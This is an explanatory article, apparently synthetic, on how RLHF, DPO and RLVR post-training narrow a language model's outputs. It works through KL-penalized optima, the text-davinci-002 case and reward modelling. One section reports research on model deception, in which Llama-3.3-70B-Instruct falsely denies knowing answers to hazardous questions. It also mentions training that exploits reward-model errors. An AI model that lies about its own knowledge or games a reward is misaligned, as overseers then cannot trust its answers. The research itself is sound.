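# Mode collapse in RLHF and RLVR: how post-training narrows a language model's outputs and what it leaves intact

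## The pretrained model's output distribution and how post-training changes it

Mode collapse in a large language model is a loss of variety in which the model gives nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a request, even though many other answers would also have been acceptable. It usually appears after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Developers use this stage to make the model follow instructions, state fewer falsehoods and refuse dangerous requests. Each of these aims requires making some answers rarer, and good answers often become rarer along with the bad ones.

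### What a base model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over the answer's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

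π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities for all possible answers to x. A setting called temperature changes how the program draws from it. At temperature 1, the program samples tokens using the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. Values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked.

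During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in a very large body of human text. The resulting base model needs more than grammar to predict well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs a procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and some account of what characters believe and want to continue a story. In their example, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a post. David has secretly been pursuing the same post and gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that could not represent concealment would predict such passages badly.

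Pretraining favours accurate prediction of human text, whether the writer is an honest expert, a liar or someone sincerely wrong. A pretrained model therefore tends to predict true sentences after the opening of an encyclopedia article and false ones after the opening of a swindler's letter. A bare question leaves open who is answering, so a base model divides its probability among several kinds of answerer. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces this view to Andreas (2022), who argued that language models infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author, and to Joshi et al. (2024), who argued that models form truthful and untruthful "personas" from their pretraining data. Marks et al. describe post-training as selecting and refining one such persona, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

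The mixture is a defect for a company selling an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, produced untruthful and toxic outputs partly because it was trained to predict the next word of Internet text rather than to safely do what a user wants.

### Four methods of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and trained GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The objective is still to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of answers that someone has chosen.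 Since probabilities must add up to one, answers unlike the demonstrations tend to become less likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that score well, rather than to imitate examples. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward answers with higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from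 that of a reference model, in this case the SFT model. Without such a penalty, training can exploit errors in the reward model and produce strange text that scores well. The penalty's weight, β, controls how strongly training favors staying close to the reference model over raising the score. For each β, an exact formula gives the distribution at which ideal training would stop.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against their probabilities under a frozen reference model. In standard DPO, the model generates no new answers during training, so it learns only from the pairs in the dataset.

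Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's outputs with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way of training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GRPO, a common algorithm, generates a group of answers to one problem and rates each against the rest of the group. The automatic check typically gives two correct solutions the same reward, no matter how much their methods differ.

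Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal with relatively little compute and data. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2 per cent as much of both as its pretraining, and OpenAI described it as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. This figure applies only to those 2022 models.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mode collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the answers to a prompt x,

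H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) log₂ π(y | x),

where the sum runs over all answers y and the unit is the bit. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and a model that chooses evenly among n answers has an entropy of log₂ n.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log₂ [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

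It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π puts probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference π_ref.

Suppose that someone asks a base model to name a river in France, and that it answers Loire, Seine, Rhône, Garonne or Danube with a probability of 20 per cent each. Its entropy is 2.32 bits. One course of post-training removes the Danube, which does not flow through France, and leaves the other four at 25 per cent each. The entropy is now 2 bits, and the divergence from the base model is 0.32 bits. A different course also removes the Danube but gives the Seine 97 per cent and the remaining three rivers 1 per cent each. That leaves an entropy of 0.24 bits and a divergence of 2.08. Both trained models are right every time, and a test of accuracy cannot tell them apart. (KL divergence also depends on direction. From the base model to either trained model it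 is infinite, because the base model sometimes gives an answer to which the trained model assigns no probability at all.)

Only the model that nearly always answers "Seine" has undergone mode collapse. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often produced the same few images repeatedly. For language models, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a trained model that concentrates on a small set of high-reward responses "while suppressing equally valid alternatives", and links this to falling entropy. Falling entropy alone is too loose a criterion, because removing the Danube, an unacceptable answer, lowered the entropy too. "Narrowing" can cover both cases, with "mode collapse" reserved for narrowing that removes acceptable answers.

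Token-level entropy can also fail to reveal a collapse, because it can stay high when a model varies its wording but tells the same story every time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which measures variety after each training stage, found that post-trained models used varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same content.

Mode collapse is easily confused with model collapse, the degradation that follows when developers train new models on text generated by earlier ones. Rare material drops out and errors accumulate with each generation. Model collapse is caused by the training data and can affect pretraining, whereas mode collapse in language models can follow from a single round of post-training on human-written data. The two can overlap. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, observes that so much ChatGPT output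 has entered the web and other developers' training sets that even models trained without RLHF imitate its sameness.

### Intended and unintended narrowing

Developers intend much of the narrowing, which moves probability away from answers few users want. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the given text, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

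Post-training can also make a model's outputs less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites studies reporting that, after RLHF, models repeat answers and converge on a few styles or meanings, even where several responses are valid. The studies also report similar effects after other preference-based training. Branwen's page mentions models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry, and models that can no longer stand in for a varied population in simulated social research.

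Developers can overlook such losses of variety because they usually grade answers one at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a typical training run in which the reward rises, the KL divergence settles, and each output scores well because it is good on the qualities being tested. The loss is visible only when many outputs are compared, and most RLHF training loops include no such measurement. A language model acting as judge can detect part of the loss if it is asked to assess variety.

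Whether narrowing is intended depends on the request. A question about a drug dose may have a single safe answer, and a model that repeats it word for word has lost nothing of value. Narrowing can lose useful variety when the request is for a poem, because many different poems would be good answers.

### Four meanings of "knowing" about bad behaviour

A model that has stopped lying may still know about lying, in any of several senses. In one sense, it knows about lying if it has the concept of a lie, meaning that something in its internal activations separates lies from honest statements and honest mistakes, and that it can use that difference, for instance to explain why David's reference in the story was deceitful.

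A model could know dangerous facts without any tendency to deceive, and it could fully understand deceit without knowing those facts. Lying requires little dangerous knowledge beyond the truth being hidden and some idea of what the listener will believe. For other harms, such as making a weapon, the facts are most of the problem.

A model is able to lie if it can produce a convincing lie under some prompt, such as a request to play a con artist. It is disposed to lie if it does so with appreciable probability in ordinary use, when nobody has asked it to. A model can have the ability without the disposition, just as an honest novelist can write good villains.

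To test whether a model lies, a researcher must establish what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the standard definition of a lie, a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false. It asks the model a neutral question three times, then asks two more questions about related details. It credits the model with a belief only if all the answers agree, and it counts no lie without a belief. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not infer their models' beliefs, so they measured truthfulness (whether statements are true) instead of honesty. InstructGPT's better scores therefore show that it produced fewer falsehoods than GPT-3, but not how many of GPT-3's falsehoods were lies.

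A model can retain a fact and still be disposed to deny knowing it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by four openly available models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it has that knowledge. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in that part, 125 took this form. A reader who took these denials at face value would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the facts. The researchers also told models to play characters, including some who know an answer but claim not to. Success in such a role is evidence only of ability, and the models did not always succeed. A judging model accepted 3,599 of 5,250 role-play answers, honest and deceptive roles combined, as clear performances.

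A model's disposition to lie is the probability it gives to lies under ordinary prompts. This probability is what post-training changes most directly and what developers observe in samples. If the share of lies falls from one in twenty to one in a thousand, the model may have lost the ability to lie, or it may have fully kept that ability, along with the concept of lying and the relevant facts. Samples from ordinary prompts cannot show which is true.

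### The case of text-davinci-002

The term "mode collapse" spread among people who study language models largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared GPT-3's base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 nearly always gave the same poor reply, that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave its chosen tokens a probability above 99 per cent.

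The best-known test asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even choice would give each number about 1 per cent. The base model came fairly close to that, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Other wordings changed the favourite, often to 33 or 42, and the top choice took from about 10 to 70 per cent of the probability. The example is clean because every number in the range is equally acceptable, and raters would have had no obvious reason to prefer 97. However, text-davinci-002 could still spread its probability when the context called for it, and it produced a fairly flat distribution when janus wrote the prompt as a Python interpreter session.

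Two further experiments suggested that post-training had done more than uniformly sharpen the base model's probabilities. A higher temperature should undo uniform sharpening, but raising it to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before any sensible variety returned. janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue. After janus inserted a remark that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, the model adapted to the remark but ended with the same sentence as before, word for word. janus called such endpoints attractors and found none like them in the base model.

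The post also includes a story from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text would end in a wedding party. Usually the story led there by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The anecdote is second-hand, with no published samples, and the prompts all came from a set of fiction. However, the model was trained toward a learned reward, which turned out to matter.

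janus had first titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In November 2022 a correction followed: several credible sources had told janus that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. OpenAI had in fact hinted as much in January, in a footnote saying that the InstructGPT models on its public service used a "similar but slightly different training method". Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on highly scored samples from models, and names the later text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model, trained with PPO against a reward model. The observations stood, but the explanation in the title did not.

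In March 2023 other researchers at Conjecture ran some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003 and did not find the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, and on a separate prompt it had the lowest. They also repeated a test in which text-davinci-002 had kept ending a story with its narrator walking out. The original davinci did much the same, though at a temperature of 0.3, which by itself makes outputs more alike. They said they knew of no strong argument why RLHF should cause more mode collapse than fine-tuning does, and suggested that the KL penalty might even limit mode collapse.

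Their test was small and mostly measured the probabilities of single numbers. Critics replied that text-davinci-003 was the more monotonous of the two models at writing poems, and that the wedding-party model might have shown ordinary entropy from one token to the next even though every story ended the same way. The tests do show that a model's outputs can narrow sharply without PPO or a reward model in its own training. They don't rule out a role for RLHF, because Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly scored samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, fine-tuning on their samples may have reproduced their narrowness. OpenAI did not publish the data that would settle this. A fair comparison needs one base model, known training data and a measurement after every stage.

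## What the reward objective does to good and bad answers

RLHF with a KL penalty is easier to analyse than the undocumented training of text-davinci-002, because a short calculation gives the output distribution that perfect training would reach. If that distribution lacks variety, the objective is the cause, and better optimization would not restore the variety.

### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

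For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π_ref the reference model's output distribution and π the distribution of the model in training. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, using natural logarithms instead of base 2, which only rescales β.

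To find the maximum, take the reference distribution and multiply each probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z.

Substituting that into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

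J(π) = β log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity and calls π* an exponential tilt of the reference model. DPO's derivation also starts from this formula, so its ideal endpoint has the same form.

Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to imitating a fixed target distribution, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. When β is very large, the target is almost the same as the reference model. As β falls toward zero, nearly all of the target's probability moves to the answers with the highest reward.

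### Rewards as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that π* has the form of a Bayesian update. Such an update starts with a prior distribution, multiplies each possibility's probability by how well that possibility fits new evidence, and rescales the results to add up to one. In π*, the reference model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the factor for how well an answer fits the evidence.

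Suppose the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp(r) produces the same distribution. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the probability of keeping each text to the tenth power, as though the text had to pass ten independent checks instead of one.

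Without the KL penalty, the objective has no prior, so if one answer has the highest reward, the optimum gives it a probability of 1. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if training explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average reward. They list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training for reward alone made outputs less fluent and less diverse. In their view, the KL penalty explains why RLHF largely avoids this. They add that methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning also work well, which suggests that the penalty is responsible.

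The Bayesian reading has acknowledged gaps. It offers little guidance on choosing β, and it does not explain why average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. Its main use here is to distinguish two causes of narrow outputs that look the same in samples, a narrow target and training that missed a broader one.

### A worked example with four answers

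Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

The new ratio is the old ratio times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

Suppose a reference model gives four possible answers to a question. Two are honest and equally good, and each earns a reward of 1, but one is five times as common as the other. The third is false and earns 0, and the fourth is harmful and earns −1. In the last column, the more common honest answer earns 1.1.

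| Answer | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, common answer earns 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common honest answer | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.833 | 0.931 |
| Rare honest answer | 0.10 | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.069 |
| Falsehood | 0.38 | 0.079 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| Harmful answer | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Bad answers become exponentially rarer as β falls. The probability of the falsehood drops from 38 per cent to 8 per cent at β = 0.5, and to about 1 in 35,000 at β = 0.1. It never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Removing an answer completely would take a reward of minus infinity or a different kind of target. For a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues mention a target that sets the probability of any text with a curse to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same.

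The two honest answers both become more common, but their ratio stays at 5 to 1 whatever the value of β because they earn the same reward. At β = 0.1, the whole distribution's entropy falls from 1.48 bits to 0.65, which is also the entropy of the two honest answers alone in the reference model. All of this narrowing comes from removing bad answers, so it is not mode collapse.

Raising the common answer's reward to 1.1 changes the ratio between the two honest answers. At β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.7, raising it from 5:1 to about 13.6:1. At β = 0.01, the ratio would be about 110,000:1. Lowering β that far adds very little safety, since with the same rewards and β = 0.2, the two bad answers already total only 0.3 per cent of the probability, and the honest ratio is about 8:1.

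An ideal KL-penalized objective can therefore remove bad answers and keep good ones if β is small compared with the reward gap between good and bad answers, but not compared with the reward gaps among the good ones. If the reward differs as much between two good answers as between a good answer and a bad one, no value of β will do both. The size of β means little by itself, because β enters the formula only as a divisor of the reward.

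### Collapse as the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary settings often produce a narrow target, so a developer with unlimited computing power and a perfect optimizer could still end up with a collapsed model. The paper calls a target multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and it describes two ways a target can fail this test.

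One cause of collapse is a low β combined with uneven rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and two answers that the reference model finds equally likely. If their rewards differ by 0.1, the better answer ends up more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In a small simulation with a low β, training collapsed onto the best-rewarded action. A higher β spread the probability over more of the good actions but also left more on poor ones.

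The other case is an uneven reference model combined with equal rewards, which is the usual situation in RLVR. The good answers then keep the same relative probabilities they had in the reference model, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. In the simulation of this case, one answer started out 15 times as likely as another, and the ratio was the same at the end.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which answer comes out ahead. Two answers are equally likely at

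β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on two groups of answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the reference model favoured the lower-scoring group. By the formula, the preference should switch to the higher-scoring group at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. In the four-answer example, an ideally trained model would give the falsehood and the rare honest answer equally often at β ≈ 0.75. With a stronger penalty, it would still give the falsehood more often.

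When rewards are uneven, a good answer can practically disappear, which is mode collapse in the full sense. The word "collapse" fits less well when rewards are equal, because the model only keeps an imbalance it already had, and the rare good answer becomes more common than before, rising from 10 to 17 per cent in the example. The solution to a KL-penalized objective need not be narrow. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* includes an example in which the desired distribution has two peaks and the reward is higher wherever the reference model gives too little probability. The optimum is then exactly the two-peaked distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise propose adjusting the rewards to change the optimum.

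Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preserving diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe KL-penalized training as designed to lose it. They appear to conflict because they put different values into the same formula. A strong penalty keeps the optimum close to the prior, and a very weak one leaves it close to the collapse that Korbak and colleagues found with no penalty.

### Why forward KL does not automatically help

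The usual penalty, D(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, D(π_ref ‖ π). A standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL spreads it across both. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on RLVR, similarly describes forward KL as covering all the modes but often putting some probability on irrelevant answers. A developer might therefore hope to preserve variety by using the forward KL as the penalty instead.

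GX-Chen and colleagues object that the illustration depends on the bell curve being too simple to match two peaks. A sufficiently flexible distribution can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. They treat language models as flexible enough to do this.

The forward penalty also measures distance from the reference model, not from the ideal target. Replacing one penalty with the other changes the optimum to

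π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded answers still keep their old ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective does not match the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not carry over. Actually minimizing the forward KL toward π* would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which nobody can draw directly. Some methods approximate this by fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring outputs.

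In the four-answer example with the common answer at 1.1 and β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives 0.902 to the common honest answer, 0.064 to the rare one, 0.033 to the falsehood and 0.0009 to the harmful answer. The honest ratio is about 14 to 1, slightly worse than under the reverse penalty, and the falsehood is far more common. Forward KL is gentler when β is very small. At β = 0.01 its honest ratio is about 104 to 1, compared with 110,000 to 1 for reverse KL. (The same β does not mean the same strictness under both penalties, so these figures show only how differently the two formulas behave.)

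### When people are almost evenly split

Honest disagreement among people can also produce a small reward gap. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, one preferred by 51 per cent of raters and the other by 49 per cent. The reward gap is the log odds of the preference, about 0.04. A model trained to maximize this reward without a penalty always gives the majority answer, even though the reward model recorded the split correctly.

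Xiao and colleagues want a model to give the two answers 51 and 49 per cent of the time, at least on questions of opinion, where no single answer is correct. A KL penalty achieves this only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With the same reference model, the formula for π* gives a split of about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and about 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues object that the KL penalty can let an uneven reference model outweigh people's preferences. Suppose that β is 1, that 90 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference model favours B by 99 to 1. The ideal RLHF model then gives A only about 8 per cent of the time. The paper calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse", where the reference model is so lopsided that training practically ignores what a group of people prefer. A perfect reward model would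 not prevent it, and neither would replacing KL with another measure from the f-divergence family. Stopping training early reduces the bias without eliminating it. The paper's proposed regularizer rewards entropy instead of closeness to the reference model, at least for plausible answers.

To test whether reference models strongly favor some answers over others, researchers generated pairs of random answers to the same prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two openly available models. The reference model often found one answer overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason, since each added token lowers a text's probability.

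This experiment compares exact strings of tokens, so it probably overstates the problem for kinds of answer, such as opinions or methods. An opinion that can be worded in thousands of ways may be common even if each wording has a tiny probability. If all the wordings earn the same reward, training multiplies the opinion's total probability by the same factor as each wording's. Mode collapse depends on how unevenly the reference model spreads probability across opinions or methods, which the pairs do not measure.

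### A small probability is still a probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the generating model cannot collapse onto one answer or a few. It bases this on a proof that if the reference model gives every possible answer nonzero probability, a property called full support, then the KL-penalized optimum does too.

The proof of full support is sound, because the formula multiplies a positive probability by an exponential, which always gives a positive result. But the proof sets no lower limit on that result. In the four-answer example with the common answer at 1.1 and β = 0.01, the rare honest answer has a probability of about 1 in 110,000, so someone who drew a thousand answers would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. At β = 0.001, it would practically never appear.

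Models trained without a KL penalty also have full support. A language model computes token probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a positive probability before rounding. Programs that discard the least likely tokens before sampling can reduce a very small probability to zero. A model with full support can still show mode collapse, which concerns what appears in a realistic number of samples. Even text-davinci-002, with its one stock reply to "Are bugs real?", had full support.

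The penalized optimum also keeps some probability on every false or harmful answer the reference model could give, so even an ideally trained model could produce one.

### How training reaches the optimum, or misses it

Without a KL penalty, the objective does not determine how a model should divide its probability among answers that tie for the highest reward, because every division gives the same average reward. The division the model ends up with depends on the path training takes, which is the subject of Sinha, Elango and Liu's *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*.

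They study a simplified model that has one adjustable score per answer, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and moves continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The score of answer i then rises at the rate p_i · a_i, because the model reinforces an answer only as often as it produces it. For any two answers,

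d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

If two good answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls ahead.

In the four-answer example with equal honest rewards, the average reward at the start is 0.58, so each honest answer has an advantage of 0.42. The common honest answer's score rises at 0.21 per unit of time and the rare one's at 0.042. If we follow the equation until the two bad answers together make up 1 per cent, the ratio of the common honest answer to the rare one grows from 5 to 1 to about 47 to 1. The rare honest answer falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, even though it always had the highest reward. The optimum under a KL penalty would have raised it to almost 17 per cent.

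The same weighting also slows the decline of rare bad answers. By that point the falsehood has dropped from 38 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The harmful answer earns the worst reward, but it has only dropped from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent because the model seldom produces it, which gives training few chances to lower its probability.

Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable even with KL regularization, but their proof covers only plain expected reward. A KL penalty adds terms to the equation that pull the honest ratio back once it exceeds 5 to 1. Their abstract describes an exponential divergence driven by reward differences, but between tied answers the drift slows as the bad answers disappear and the advantages shrink. If every answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and there would be no drift.

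They also ran a simulation in which a program moves across a grid and can finish at either of two equally rewarded endpoints, A and B. There are 35 paths to A and 7 to B. They trained the program with GRPO, the group-based algorithm common in RLVR, plus an entropy bonus. It found both endpoints early and then went to A almost every time. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the optimum would have been to reach A and B in a ratio of 35 to 7, again 5 to 1, so training narrowed the program's behavior much more than the objective required.

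Random sampling can narrow a model even where the exact equation predicts no movement. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, confirm that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. But real updates use a limited batch of samples. If a model gives two good answers in a ratio of 5 to 1, a batch of ten will miss the rarer one about 16 per cent of the time, and training on that batch makes it rarer still. Other batches contain too many copies of it and make it more common. These errors cancel on average, but variety does not fully recover, because a very rare answer hardly ever appears in a batch that could restore it.

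Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with a reward of 1. Its expected entropy falls even though the average update is zero. The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's parameters along each update, which may not hold for real networks. Their theorem also predicts a decline in expected entropy when every sample gets a reward of −1, even though this mostly lowers the probability of common answers and might be expected to increase variety. When they tested this, entropy dropped occasionally but sharply.

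Real training departs from the optimum in other ways too. It stops after a limited number of steps, often while the model is still closer to the reference than π* is. It also changes parameters that all answers share, so reinforcing one answer can raise or lower the probability of others that training never sampled. This sharing matters most for very rare answers. At β = 0.1, the optimum in the four-answer example gives the harmful answer a probability of 7 in 100 billion, so a model at the optimum would have to write about 15 billion answers to produce it once. No training run samples a single prompt that often, so the harmful answer's actual probability depends mainly on how the network generalizes from other answers and prompts.

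## How human preferences become a reward, and what it favours

The reward model in RLHF learns from people's choices between answers, so the language model inherits whatever those choices favour, along with any errors the reward model makes in predicting them.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability:

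P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss.

Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 75 of them choose A. A reward model that scores both answers equally predicts an even split, and its average loss is 0.69. Raising A's score lowers the loss until the gap between the scores reaches 1.10, where the predicted probability of choosing A is 75 per cent and the loss is 0.56. A gap of 3 would raise the loss to 0.80, because the predicted probability of choosing B would be only about 5 per cent, while 25 of the raters chose it. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point for InstructGPT by shifting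 all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The formula also links comparisons that share an answer. If B also beats a third answer, C, by 75 to 25, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the formula predicts that 90 per cent of raters will prefer A to C. If only 60 per cent do, no three scores can reproduce all the results, so training produces scores that only approximate them.

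OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. A contractor who ranked nine answers to a prompt produced 36 pairwise comparisons.

Training a language model toward these scores exaggerates majority preferences, as it did with the 51 to 49 split. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than B by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

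### One score for raters who disagree

A 75 to 25 split can arise in more than one way. Every rater may lean slightly towards A and sometimes choose B, or three-quarters may firmly prefer A because it is short while the rest firmly prefer B because it is detailed. The reward model learns the same reward gap of 1.10 in both cases, though in the second case a good assistant would give different people different answers.

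The scores also omit the reasons for a choice. One rater may pick A because it is accurate, another because it is brief, and a third because B sounds condescending, but all three record only "A". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters who share values but understand "helpful" or "honest" differently. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters tend to judge it by whichever quality stands out at the time. When unsure raters are forced to choose, their labels may not reflect any preference. The paper recommends asking about specific qualities separately, or telling raters how to weigh them, for instance accuracy before fluency.

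InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. They would agree at that rate if they split about 84 to 16 on every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 45 per cent of comparisons and chose at random on the rest. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, and one label is not enough to tell whether raters would have agreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

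A reward model trained on pooled preferences can also predict the choices of similar raters it wasn't trained on. OpenAI trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of its contractors. The models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for those in the training group. But most of these contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, following the same written instructions.

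### InstructGPT's truthfulness and toxicity

The first large test of whether such a reward selects good answers had mixed results. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also made up less information than GPT-3 and did better on TruthfulQA, even without being told to be truthful. Excluding the questions that the test's designers chose because GPT-3 tended to fail them reduced the TruthfulQA gain by a couple of percentage points. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

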